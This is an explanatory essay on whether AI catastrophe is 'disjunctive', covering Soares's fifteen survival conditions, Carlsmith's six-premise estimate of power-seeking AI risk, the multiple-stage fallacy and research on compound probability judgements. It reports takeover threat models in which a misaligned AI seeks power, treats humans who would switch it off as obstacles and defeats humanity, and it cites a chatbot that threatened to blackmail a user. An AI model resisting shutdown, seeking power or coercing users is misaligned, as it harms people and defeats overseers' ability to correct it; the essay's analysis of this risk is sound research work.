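# The argument that AI ruin is disjunctive while survival is conjunctive

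## What did Soares claim, and what do "disjunctive" and "conjunctive" mean here?

The disjunctive argument for AI ruin holds that humanity survives the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence only if many separate things go right, and that failure at any one of them could be enough to cause ruin. Ruin here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Nate Soares (2022) gave the argument this form in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* and put the chance of ruin above 90%.

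Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He left Google for MIRI in 2014 and was its executive director from 2015 to 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that making such a system share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. Soares wrote the 2022 post after this change in outlook. MIRI has since shifted much of its effort to public communication, and calls for a stop to AI development until someone has worked out how to make such a system share human values.

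### AGI, alignment and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, treats the gap between them as small, partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. *The Problem* also cites precedents, chiefly the board game Go, where AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one within a year.

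Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is powerful enough to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that sent a user a string of threats nobody had intended, beginning "I can blackmail you". According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

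MIRI's fear is about superintelligence, which it expects to pursue long-term goals persistently because solving hard problems over long periods requires that. A human who wants to switch off such a system or change its goals is an obstacle to it, and more power and resources help with almost any goal. If the system's goals are wrong, it is in conflict with its makers, and MIRI expects the makers to lose.

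### Chains, stereos and the probability of ruin

An outcome is conjunctive if it requires every item on a list to happen, and disjunctive if any one item is enough. For example, a chain holds a load only if every link holds, so holding is conjunctive. This is equivalent to saying that the chain breaks if any link breaks, so breaking is disjunctive.

Engineers have worked with this distinction for a long time. They speak of a series system, which fails if any part fails, and a parallel system, which works as long as one part works. *Reliability* (2002), a University of Texas textbook chapter, uses a stereo as its example. The CD player works with probability 0.97, the amplifier with 0.99 and each of two speakers with 0.98. If the stereo needs all four parts, its chance of working is

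0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose the stereo needs only one working speaker. The two speakers then form a parallel system within the chain, and that system fails only if both speakers fail. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the probability that the whole stereo works rises to about 0.96.

Soares's picture of survival is a series system. Call the things that must go right C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ. If humanity survives exactly when all of them hold, then ruin is whatever remains:

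P(ruin) = 1 − P(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ)

This identity holds however the conditions are related. Multiplying their separate probabilities assumes that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the probability that another does. The stereo calculation makes this assumption, but Soares grants that his conditions are correlated, and he gives no probability for any single condition. As a rough illustration, fifteen independent conditions that are each 90% likely have about a 21% chance of all holding. At 80% each, the chance is 3.5%. For survival to be less than 10% likely, fifteen independent and equally likely conditions would each have to be less than about 86% likely.

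A disjunctive outcome need not be probable. The stereo has four ways to fail but still works 92% of the time because each part is very reliable. The title of Soares's post makes two claims, "likely" and "disjunctive", and the second supports the first only if a fair number of the conditions are hard to meet.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also uses "disjunctive", but to describe the hypothesis that an AGI skilled in science and mathematics could quickly outperform humans. Any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for the machine to do so. Soares's post instead lists things that people might fail to do.

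### The post of 27 July 2022

Soares claimed that most of the possible outcomes are ruin and that survival is the narrow target. He published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, because people kept thinking he believed the reverse. By his account, they took him to mean that humanity would have to "walk a tightrope, traverse an obstacle course, and thread a needle" to reach catastrophe, and they asked how he could be so confident that it would. Some of them had already read Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of difficulties from the same year with which Soares mostly agreed, and were still confused.

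In a footnote, Soares corrected a second misreading. Several people had thought he was saying that ruin is unlikely but would be so harmful that it deserves attention anyway. He flatly rejected this and estimated that ruin is more than 90% likely "in our lifetimes".

That number covers only misalignment. Soares left out misuse, where people deliberately use a working AI to cause harm. If humanity had cleared every hurdle on his list, he would feel fairly optimistic about the good sense of whoever was then in charge, and the remaining risks would look moderate and tractable. The number is also unconditional, so it already accounts for the possibility that humanity never has to face the alignment problem in the form he describes. By contrast, *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leadership, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" assuming governments mount no aggressive policy response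 in the near term.

Soares several times called his argument a toy model, and wrote that his real views were subtler, included more factors and were harder to put into words. In short, he claimed that "a lot of things need to go right", and he sorted these things into three groups, with fifteen main entries in total: the world into which AGI arrives, the science of alignment, and the organisation that develops AGI first.

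| | State of the world |
|---|---|
| 1 | A deployment strategy exists: a way to use an early AGI, no more capable than people can realistically align, that prevents the destruction of the world |
| 2 | At least one leading organisation knows such a strategy and accepts it |
| 3 | At least one leading organisation has time to build AGI, align it and deploy it; very likely this means a lead of several years, or rivals who are all cautious and friendly |
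| 4 | No governing power, local or global, flails in a way that stops a group from saving the world with AGI |
| | **Technical alignment** |
| 5 | Some people see alignment as their job, and their work is a central input to how developers build and deploy AGI |
| 6 | They see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it |
| 7 | They work on the problems in a productive way |
| 8 | Their results build on one another, or the problems need few steps in sequence, or the teams have a lot of time |
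| 9 | They do much of the work with no actual AGI to study, or the world avoids deploying misaligned AGI until they finish |
| | **The organisation that reaches AGI first** |
| 10 | Its teams care about alignment in the right ways |
| 11 | Its bureaucracy can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, very likely under immense social and time pressure |
| 12 | People inside it can detect dangerous warning signs, and they may need a great deal of social capital there |
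| 13 | The team does not split in a way that spreads AGI technology to other organisations |
| 14 | The team does not leak AGI technology, on purpose or by accident |
| 15 | The team does not leak insights before AGI, so far as secrecy lengthens its lead time (how long it has before a rival can build an equally capable system) |

The post gives few reasons for any of these conditions, so most of the case for each has to come from other sources. A commenter called RAB complained that the post read as instruction for people unfamiliar with the view, when the debate needed an answer to informed critics. RAB also named possibilities that the model leaves out: a warning shot (an AI incident alarming enough to provoke a huge effort but limited enough to leave people able to make one), a later arrival of AGI than MIRI expected, or a very slow rise in AI abilities. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague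 who had helped edit the text, replied that the intended readers already knew MIRI was pessimistic but could not see where "it's disjunctive" was coming from. That seems a fair account, since the post mainly explains how the belief is structured.

### What the toy model leaves open

The list is less strictly conjunctive than the title suggests. Conditions 3, 8 and 9 each contain an "or", so each can be met in more than one way. Soares also notes that good enough technical solutions might remove the need for good team dynamics or for global coordination, and concludes that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive". The wording is a little loose, because the factors on the list are successes, and he regards successes as conjunctive and failures as disjunctive. His point is that some of the failures, taken alone, might not be fatal.

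Soares also describes each of the three groups as non-exhaustive. If survival has requirements beyond the fifteen he listed, ruin is at least as likely as the identity gives for those fifteen. But the possibility of surviving by some route outside the list makes ruin less likely. Soares notes that the model assumes humanity has "an actual alignment problem to face", under some time pressure, and that this might turn out false. People might, for instance, first achieve whole-brain emulation, a fast and faithful simulation of a human brain on a computer, though he adds that this would bring plenty of risks of its own.

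Routes of this kind put a floor under the chance of survival. In symbols, with "escape" for surviving by avoiding the alignment problem altogether:

P(survival) = P(escape) + P(no escape) × P(all conditions met, given no escape)

Suppose the chance of escape is 5% and the chance of meeting every condition otherwise is 1%. The chance of survival is then about 6%, and adding more conditions cannot bring it below 5%. For Soares's overall probability of ruin to stay above 90%, the combined chance of all the escape routes must be less than 10%. He accepts this, saying that he is pessimistic about the non-AGI strategies he knows of.

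A larger gap came up on the day of publication. A commenter called titotal objected that the argument takes it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and never lists this as a premise. An AI might do things its makers do not want, titotal added, without those things involving human extinction. The objection matters for the arithmetic. Leave the escape routes aside and let w be the probability that a failure somewhere on the list really does end in ruin. Then

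P(ruin) = w × P(at least one condition fails)

If w is 50%, ruin cannot be more than 50% likely, no matter how long the list grows. An estimate above 90% for the probability of ruin requires w to be above 90% too.

Bensinger answered with reasons to think w is high. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, so engineers who deliberately build a system for science should be able to do much better. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint but granted that it proves nothing about sciences that depend on data from the physical world. Unlike Go, taking control from eight billion people has no fixed rules or perfect simulator. Bensinger claimed only that, if alignment fails, at least one early system will be capable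 enough to defeat humanity. He counted a system as early if it was built within five years of the point at which developers could first build an AI to do all the work of human engineers in some hard science. This claim is also disjunctive, because it would be true even if several AGIs failed to defeat humanity, as long as a later one in that period succeeded.

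## Why does it matter which outcome is broken into steps?

Soares's list breaks survival into steps. In 2021 he had reviewed a report that broke catastrophe into steps, and his argument about ruin grew out of the dispute over that report. He worried about cautious people giving every step a middling probability, because this makes the final outcome look improbable, whichever outcome it is. The choice of which outcome to break into steps therefore partly determines the answer.

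### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In it, he estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from humanity. He borrowed the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That is close to what Soares means by ruin.

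Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what they could do with power over people. If all six of his premises hold by 2070, the result is catastrophe.

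| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
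| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

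Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance of total disempowerment in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith thought it still a long way from there to losing everything. Multiplying numbers of this kind does not assume independence, because the chain rule of probability holds for any events:

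P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier ones)

The form of the calculation is sound, so if 5% is far too low, either some of the six numbers are too low or catastrophe has a good chance of happening without all six premises being true.

Carlsmith warned that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises having come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the result. And a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He therefore called his estimates lower bounds, though he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if any of the premises turned out false. He did not put much weight on the exact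 figure, which ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high inputs. His central estimate varied from 1% to 10%, depending partly on his mood.

As a partial check, he restated the argument in an appendix with three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. He assigned these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as lists of ways for humanity to be fine, and got about 95%.

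### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of this problem is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or just under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, was about 75%.

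In a Facebook post, Yudkowsky called Silver's reasoning a clear instance of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. This procedure can make almost anything look improbable, including things that then happen.

Yudkowsky's main criticism was that people use the wrong probabilities for the later stages. Silver needed the chance that Trump would pass the sixth stage if he had already passed the first five. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates the following spring. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages were passed find this hard to do, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than actually being surprised.

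A model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is about 50%, as in Silver's estimate. But his chance of passing all six is about 6%, nearly four times Silver's figure. If he passes the first four, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 59% rather than 25%.

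Yudkowsky also pointed out that people forget alternative routes, and so multiply by the probability of a stage that the outcome does not need. Finally, he criticised people's preference for probabilities near the middle. The market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates, and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Those estimates would have seemed overconfident without a market to support them. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities that high can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages, which a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to do.

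Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning this way, which seems too strong. He was most scathing about Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman answered in a post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and in a reply attached to Yudkowsky's text. He said that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was by far the most likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the discussion recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

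Another commenter explained why Kaufman's answer might not be enough. By Kaufman's figures, the chance of someone being frozen and kept frozen successfully was only about 3%. If that happened, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely to succeed too. Kaufman's estimate had about thirty steps, and it is very hard to account for everything that success at the earlier ones would imply. This is a reason to distrust very long lists of steps, though it hardly justifies giving up on multiplying probabilities.

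The Trump case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky granted that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) agreed that the six-stages theory had set Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, on a wrong path. But it argued that an observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, so part of the problem may have been slowness to accept new evidence. People can also err in the other direction. Van Gelder's *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discussed the alleged tendency to forget to multiply the probabilities of independent events.

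### Soares's objection to the 5%

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, accused Carlsmith of the same mistake. Suppose someone breaks an argument into n steps that must all hold, and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each one. The probabilities will then cluster around one half, and the result will be close to

1/2ⁿ.

That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between them, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worried that the report's probabilities came mostly from the fallacy.

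Nor did the positively phrased versions reassure him. Humanity avoids Carlsmith's catastrophe if any one of the premises fails, so a list of ways for them to fail is disjunctive. Someone who gives each item on such a list a probability of one half will get

1 − 1/2ⁿ = (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ,

or 63/64 for six items and 7/8 for three. The 95% chance of being fine is therefore the same calculation as the 5% chance of catastrophe, and cannot serve as a check on it. Carlsmith replied that he had included the positive versions mainly for a different reason. He thought some readers might consider it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim put to them, and so give low probabilities to whatever they were asked about.

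The match with the geometric mean does not prove much. Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, and he gave a reason for each. In his three-premise version, the typical probability is about 36%, well below 50%. If the format alone had determined his answer, that version should have come out nearer 12.5%, the product of three probabilities of 50%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions, so he may have carried the 5% over from the longer list.

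Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected. He guessed that he too would get a lower number with six premises. When he tried it, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Soares took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself, and thought the true figure was higher than either result.

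His experiment also suggests that the number of steps is not the main source of disagreement. Doubling it lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, while the gap between him and Carlsmith on the same three premises is about 72 points. Soares's estimate is 17 times Carlsmith's. He gives 1.3 times Carlsmith's probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070, 2.7 times his probability that alignment is much harder, and nearly 5 times his probability that the resulting systems cause an existential catastrophe. Soares said that a gap this large implied real disagreement about the world, and spent most of the review on that disagreement. Carlsmith agreed. He gave more weight than Soares to optimistic possibilities on many questions, such as how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI abilities rise and how competently people respond. He therefore thought many premises had a substantial chance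 of being false when Soares was more than 90% confident in them.

### A conjunctive case for survival

Soares proposed two ways to counteract the fallacy. One is to let the later probabilities become extreme. If one or two of the surprises on a list have already happened, some underlying force probably makes the others likely too. The future also tends not to follow anyone's list, so if it matches the first few stages that someone named in advance, that person probably understood something about how events would unfold. The later probabilities should then be so high that splitting the stages further would not lower the total much.

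His other proposal is to break survival into steps as well, and then to compare the two conjunctive arguments. The 2022 post builds on this idea. In the example he gave Carlsmith, humanity makes it to 2070 alive only if it has

- at least 20 years to prepare,
- a technical alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and
- a research culture that is competently conscious of alignment.

A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival would then be

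0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225.

This makes ruin 77.5% likely, using probabilities no more extreme than Carlsmith's. Soares said these were not his own estimates, and the result is close to his 77% only by coincidence. He wanted to show what a conjunctive argument for survival feels like. Anyone who finds both lists reasonable has to explain how catastrophe can be 5% likely and survival at most 22.5% likely.

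The two results are logically compatible. Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for catastrophe, so catastrophe is at least as likely as their product, 5%. Soares's three conditions are meant to be necessary for survival, which makes their product, 22.5%, the highest probability survival could have. Both could be right if, in most catastrophes, at least one of Carlsmith's premises was false. They conflict only when Carlsmith treats his lower bound as close to the true probability.

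At least 72% of the probability then belongs to futures in which at least one of Carlsmith's premises and at least one of Soares's conditions fail. Carlsmith's estimate counts nearly all of these futures as survival, and Soares's example counts all of them as ruin. Multiplying the probabilities gives no reason to count them either way. The crux is therefore what happens by default when things go partly right and partly wrong.

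### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered in the review itself. He thought each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation should capture. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction really has several improbable parts, and anyone assessing it should multiply their probabilities. So a general rule against long lists, or in favour of disjunctive ones, would be a mistake.

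Carlsmith thought that if several steps depend on a common cause, that cause should be its own premise. For example, Trump's nomination may have depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner. A good forecast would estimate the chance of that directly, and allow some chance that he would win even if he was not. For AI, the common causes Carlsmith suggested were a sudden rise in abilities, general civilisational incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right in general. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and either when AGI arrives or how well people respond. If someone's estimates of these are correlated, he thought, it is mostly because evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one of them is also evidence about the others.

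According to Bensinger's summary of his response in the review, Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but maintained that survival is properly conjunctive. He argued that Carlsmith would overestimate the chance of survival by breaking it up disjunctively, unless he was unusually good at making his conditional probabilities extreme, and Soares saw no sign of that in the numbers. The disagreement was now about the world rather than arithmetic. Soares was claiming that survival requires many separate things, and he spelled out that claim in his 2022 list.

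Carlsmith also denied that he had padded his argument. The claims that AI will arrive by 2070, that alignment is hard, and that people will fail and die are plainly different, and a reasonable person can be unsure of each for unrelated reasons, so he considered three premises close to the minimum. He accepted that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if alignment was easy and people still got it wrong, but he doubted that such cases made up anywhere near half of the total risk. If that is correct, the true probability is less than double the figure he got by multiplying his premises' probabilities, so below about 10%. This seems a good answer to the charge of padding, but it does not show that his individual probabilities are high enough, because a person can set three probabilities too low as easily as six.

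His most important reply was about Soares's survival list. Carlsmith said that the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three items, and that the probability of this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that was not especially competent might still solve a pretty easy version of the problem. Suppose that meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and that missing at least one still leaves a 20% chance. The probability of survival becomes

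0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 0.38.

If missing a condition leaves a 50% chance, the result is 61%. The same objection applies to Soares's 2022 list, where he conceded that some successes might make others unnecessary.

Carlsmith added that it is unclear what the probability of needing all three things would mean. Someone who thinks humanity has some chance without them already believes they are not strictly necessary. He suggested asking instead how likely one would be, after more thought, to conclude that ruin is nearly certain without all three.

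Soares's comparison shows that the six-step calculation alone cannot justify the 5% estimate, since equally moderate probabilities on a different list give a very different answer. The comparison does not show that 5% is too low, a claim he based on his pessimism about alignment and about how people would handle it. Carlsmith's reply shows that a conjunctive case for survival is only as strong as the claim that each item is necessary for survival. But he gave little argument that his own premises were nearly necessary for catastrophe, beyond saying that nearly every story of catastrophe he knew of included most of them.

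### What the superforecasters did with the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, about Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers, which appear below next to Carlsmith's original figures and Soares's six quick estimates.

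| | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' median estimate that all six premises would hold was 1%. That is five times the product of their median answers on the separate premises, and the difference is in the direction Soares would expect. The comparison is not a clean test, because the product of a group's medians can differ from its median overall estimate even if every member is consistent. Experiments on how people judge probabilities can better isolate the effect.

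In any case, it cannot explain most of the gap with Soares, because the superforecasters' direct estimate was still far below 77%. They were also willing to give an extreme probability, though a low one. They put the chance that humanity would be disempowered at 5%, even in a world where AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. They disagreed with Soares mainly about whether misaligned systems would go on to defeat humanity, the step that titotal said was missing from Soares's 2022 list.

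Carlsmith did not revise his views much in response. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, but he was not much persuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments and was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-term questions. He also considered the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics, on which he was less inclined to defer to forecasters.

### The same objection to long survival lists

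Critics can also accuse pessimists of the multiple-stage fallacy. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* presents a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change once people can no longer correct an AI. People foresee three-quarters of these changes and try to prepare for them, but some of their solutions fail on the first critical try. Simplicia asks whether this reasoning resembles the multiple-stage fallacy, which Doomimir has mocked elsewhere.

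The comparison is fair if the pessimist relies only on the number of problems. As with the stereo, the chance of success depends on how reliable each part is. People with a 99% chance of handling each of two dozen independent problems would have a 79% chance of handling them all.

Soares's 2022 post avoids the arithmetical form of the mistake because it doesn't multiply any probabilities. But a reader who gives each of the fifteen conditions a 50% chance, and treats them as independent, will conclude that humanity's chance of survival is 1 in 32,768. That number would come almost entirely from the length of the list, just as Soares feared that Carlsmith's 5% came from having six premises.

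## Does breaking an outcome into steps distort people's estimates?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how people judge outcomes that have several parts, and the results only partly support Soares. People tend to be too optimistic about plans in which every step must succeed, which supports his argument. But they also tend to think a failure more likely after reading a list of ways it could happen, which counts against him because his post is such a list.

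### Bets on coloured marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), describes three of these gambles, in which players drew marbles and put each one back after drawing it.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
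| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven. In both comparisons, they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

The probabilities of winning the two seven-draw bets add up to 1. The chance of seven reds in a row is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and the chance of at least one white marble in those seven draws is 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, so anyone who overestimates the first underestimates the second. If survival has the structure Soares gives it, people who judge it the same way will overestimate survival and underestimate ruin.

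Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to anchoring, which means starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. Here people start from the 90% or 10% chance on each draw. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also makes people too confident that a project will finish on time and leads them to underestimate how often complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, fail.

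This is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which breaking an outcome into steps makes it look too improbable, because the two mistakes come from different procedures. People choosing between bets judge the whole series intuitively and underestimate how much seven small risks add up. Someone who commits the multiple-stage fallacy does multiply, but uses probabilities that are too moderate. So a reader who skims Soares's fifteen conditions may be too hopeful about survival, while one who gives each condition 50% and multiplies may be far too pessimistic.

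The marble bets are a reason to distrust optimism about long plans, but they do not show how large either error would be in a forecast about AI. An error of just over two percentage points is enough to make a person pick the wrong bet, and the choice does not show how far off they were. The players also knew the chance of each draw, that the draws were independent, and exactly what they needed to win. With Soares's list, people disagree about how likely each condition is, how strongly the conditions are correlated, and whether survival requires all of them. Nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event like the arrival of AGI, so a forecast cannot be checked against it.

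A combination of events cannot be more likely than any one of them, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* that both lay people and experts systematically judged some combinations to be more likely than one of their parts. The same error appeared in political forecasting. Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less probable. This is a reason for caution about any vivid account of the future, whether it describes an AI takeover or a particular plan that saves everyone.

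### Lists of ways to fail

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, republished 2012), used one for a car that won't start. Their tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches missing.

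People who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "other". Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% there. The figures below, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), compare the share people put under "other" on the shortened trees with the share that would have matched the full-tree answers.

| Group | Branches missing | Put under "other" | Needed to match |
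|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did little better than the students. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. *Fault Trees* also reported that presenting one branch as two made that kind of failure seem more important, but adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

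The experiment shows that people's answers are inconsistent, but not whether the long list or the short one brings them closer to the truth, because the researchers compared groups with each other and not with records of real breakdowns. Slovic and colleagues worried mainly about lists that are too short. For example, the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls, and the aircraft failed in several early flights.

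People may also have a fairly sensible reason to put little under "other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that people trust the tree to be reasonably complete. Someone who trusts the tree to include the main causes has grounds for thinking that little is missing. Readers of Soares's list have less reason to think so, since he told them it was incomplete.

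Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

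Splitting A into explicit cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. For instance, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than one from "natural causes". Suppose ruin and survival each start with a support of 1, so a reader thinks ruin is 50% likely. If a list of ways to fail doubles the support for ruin, the reader's estimate rises to 67%. If a similar list of ways to survive then doubles the support for survival, the estimate returns to 50%.

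To test whether people take the mention of a case as a hint that it is likely, Tversky and Koehler had each participant take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit could not be a hint, but the average estimates still added up to more than 100%. The effect also occurs in people with practical experience. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first went through the possibilities inside it.

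Unpacking can lower an estimate as well as raise it. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which it often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already easily think of the details. They argue that a longer description feels less simple, which people take as a sign that the event is less likely. Soares's list may therefore affect newcomers more than readers who already know the debate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

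Soares described fifteen things that could go wrong and said much less about how humanity might survive even if some of them did. If support theory is correct, this imbalance alone would make many readers more pessimistic. Some of the added pessimism may be justified, because some readers will have learned of a real danger they had not considered. But anyone who wants to use the list as evidence should write an equally detailed list of ways to survive and see how much of the pessimism remains.

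### Does multiplying improve forecasts?

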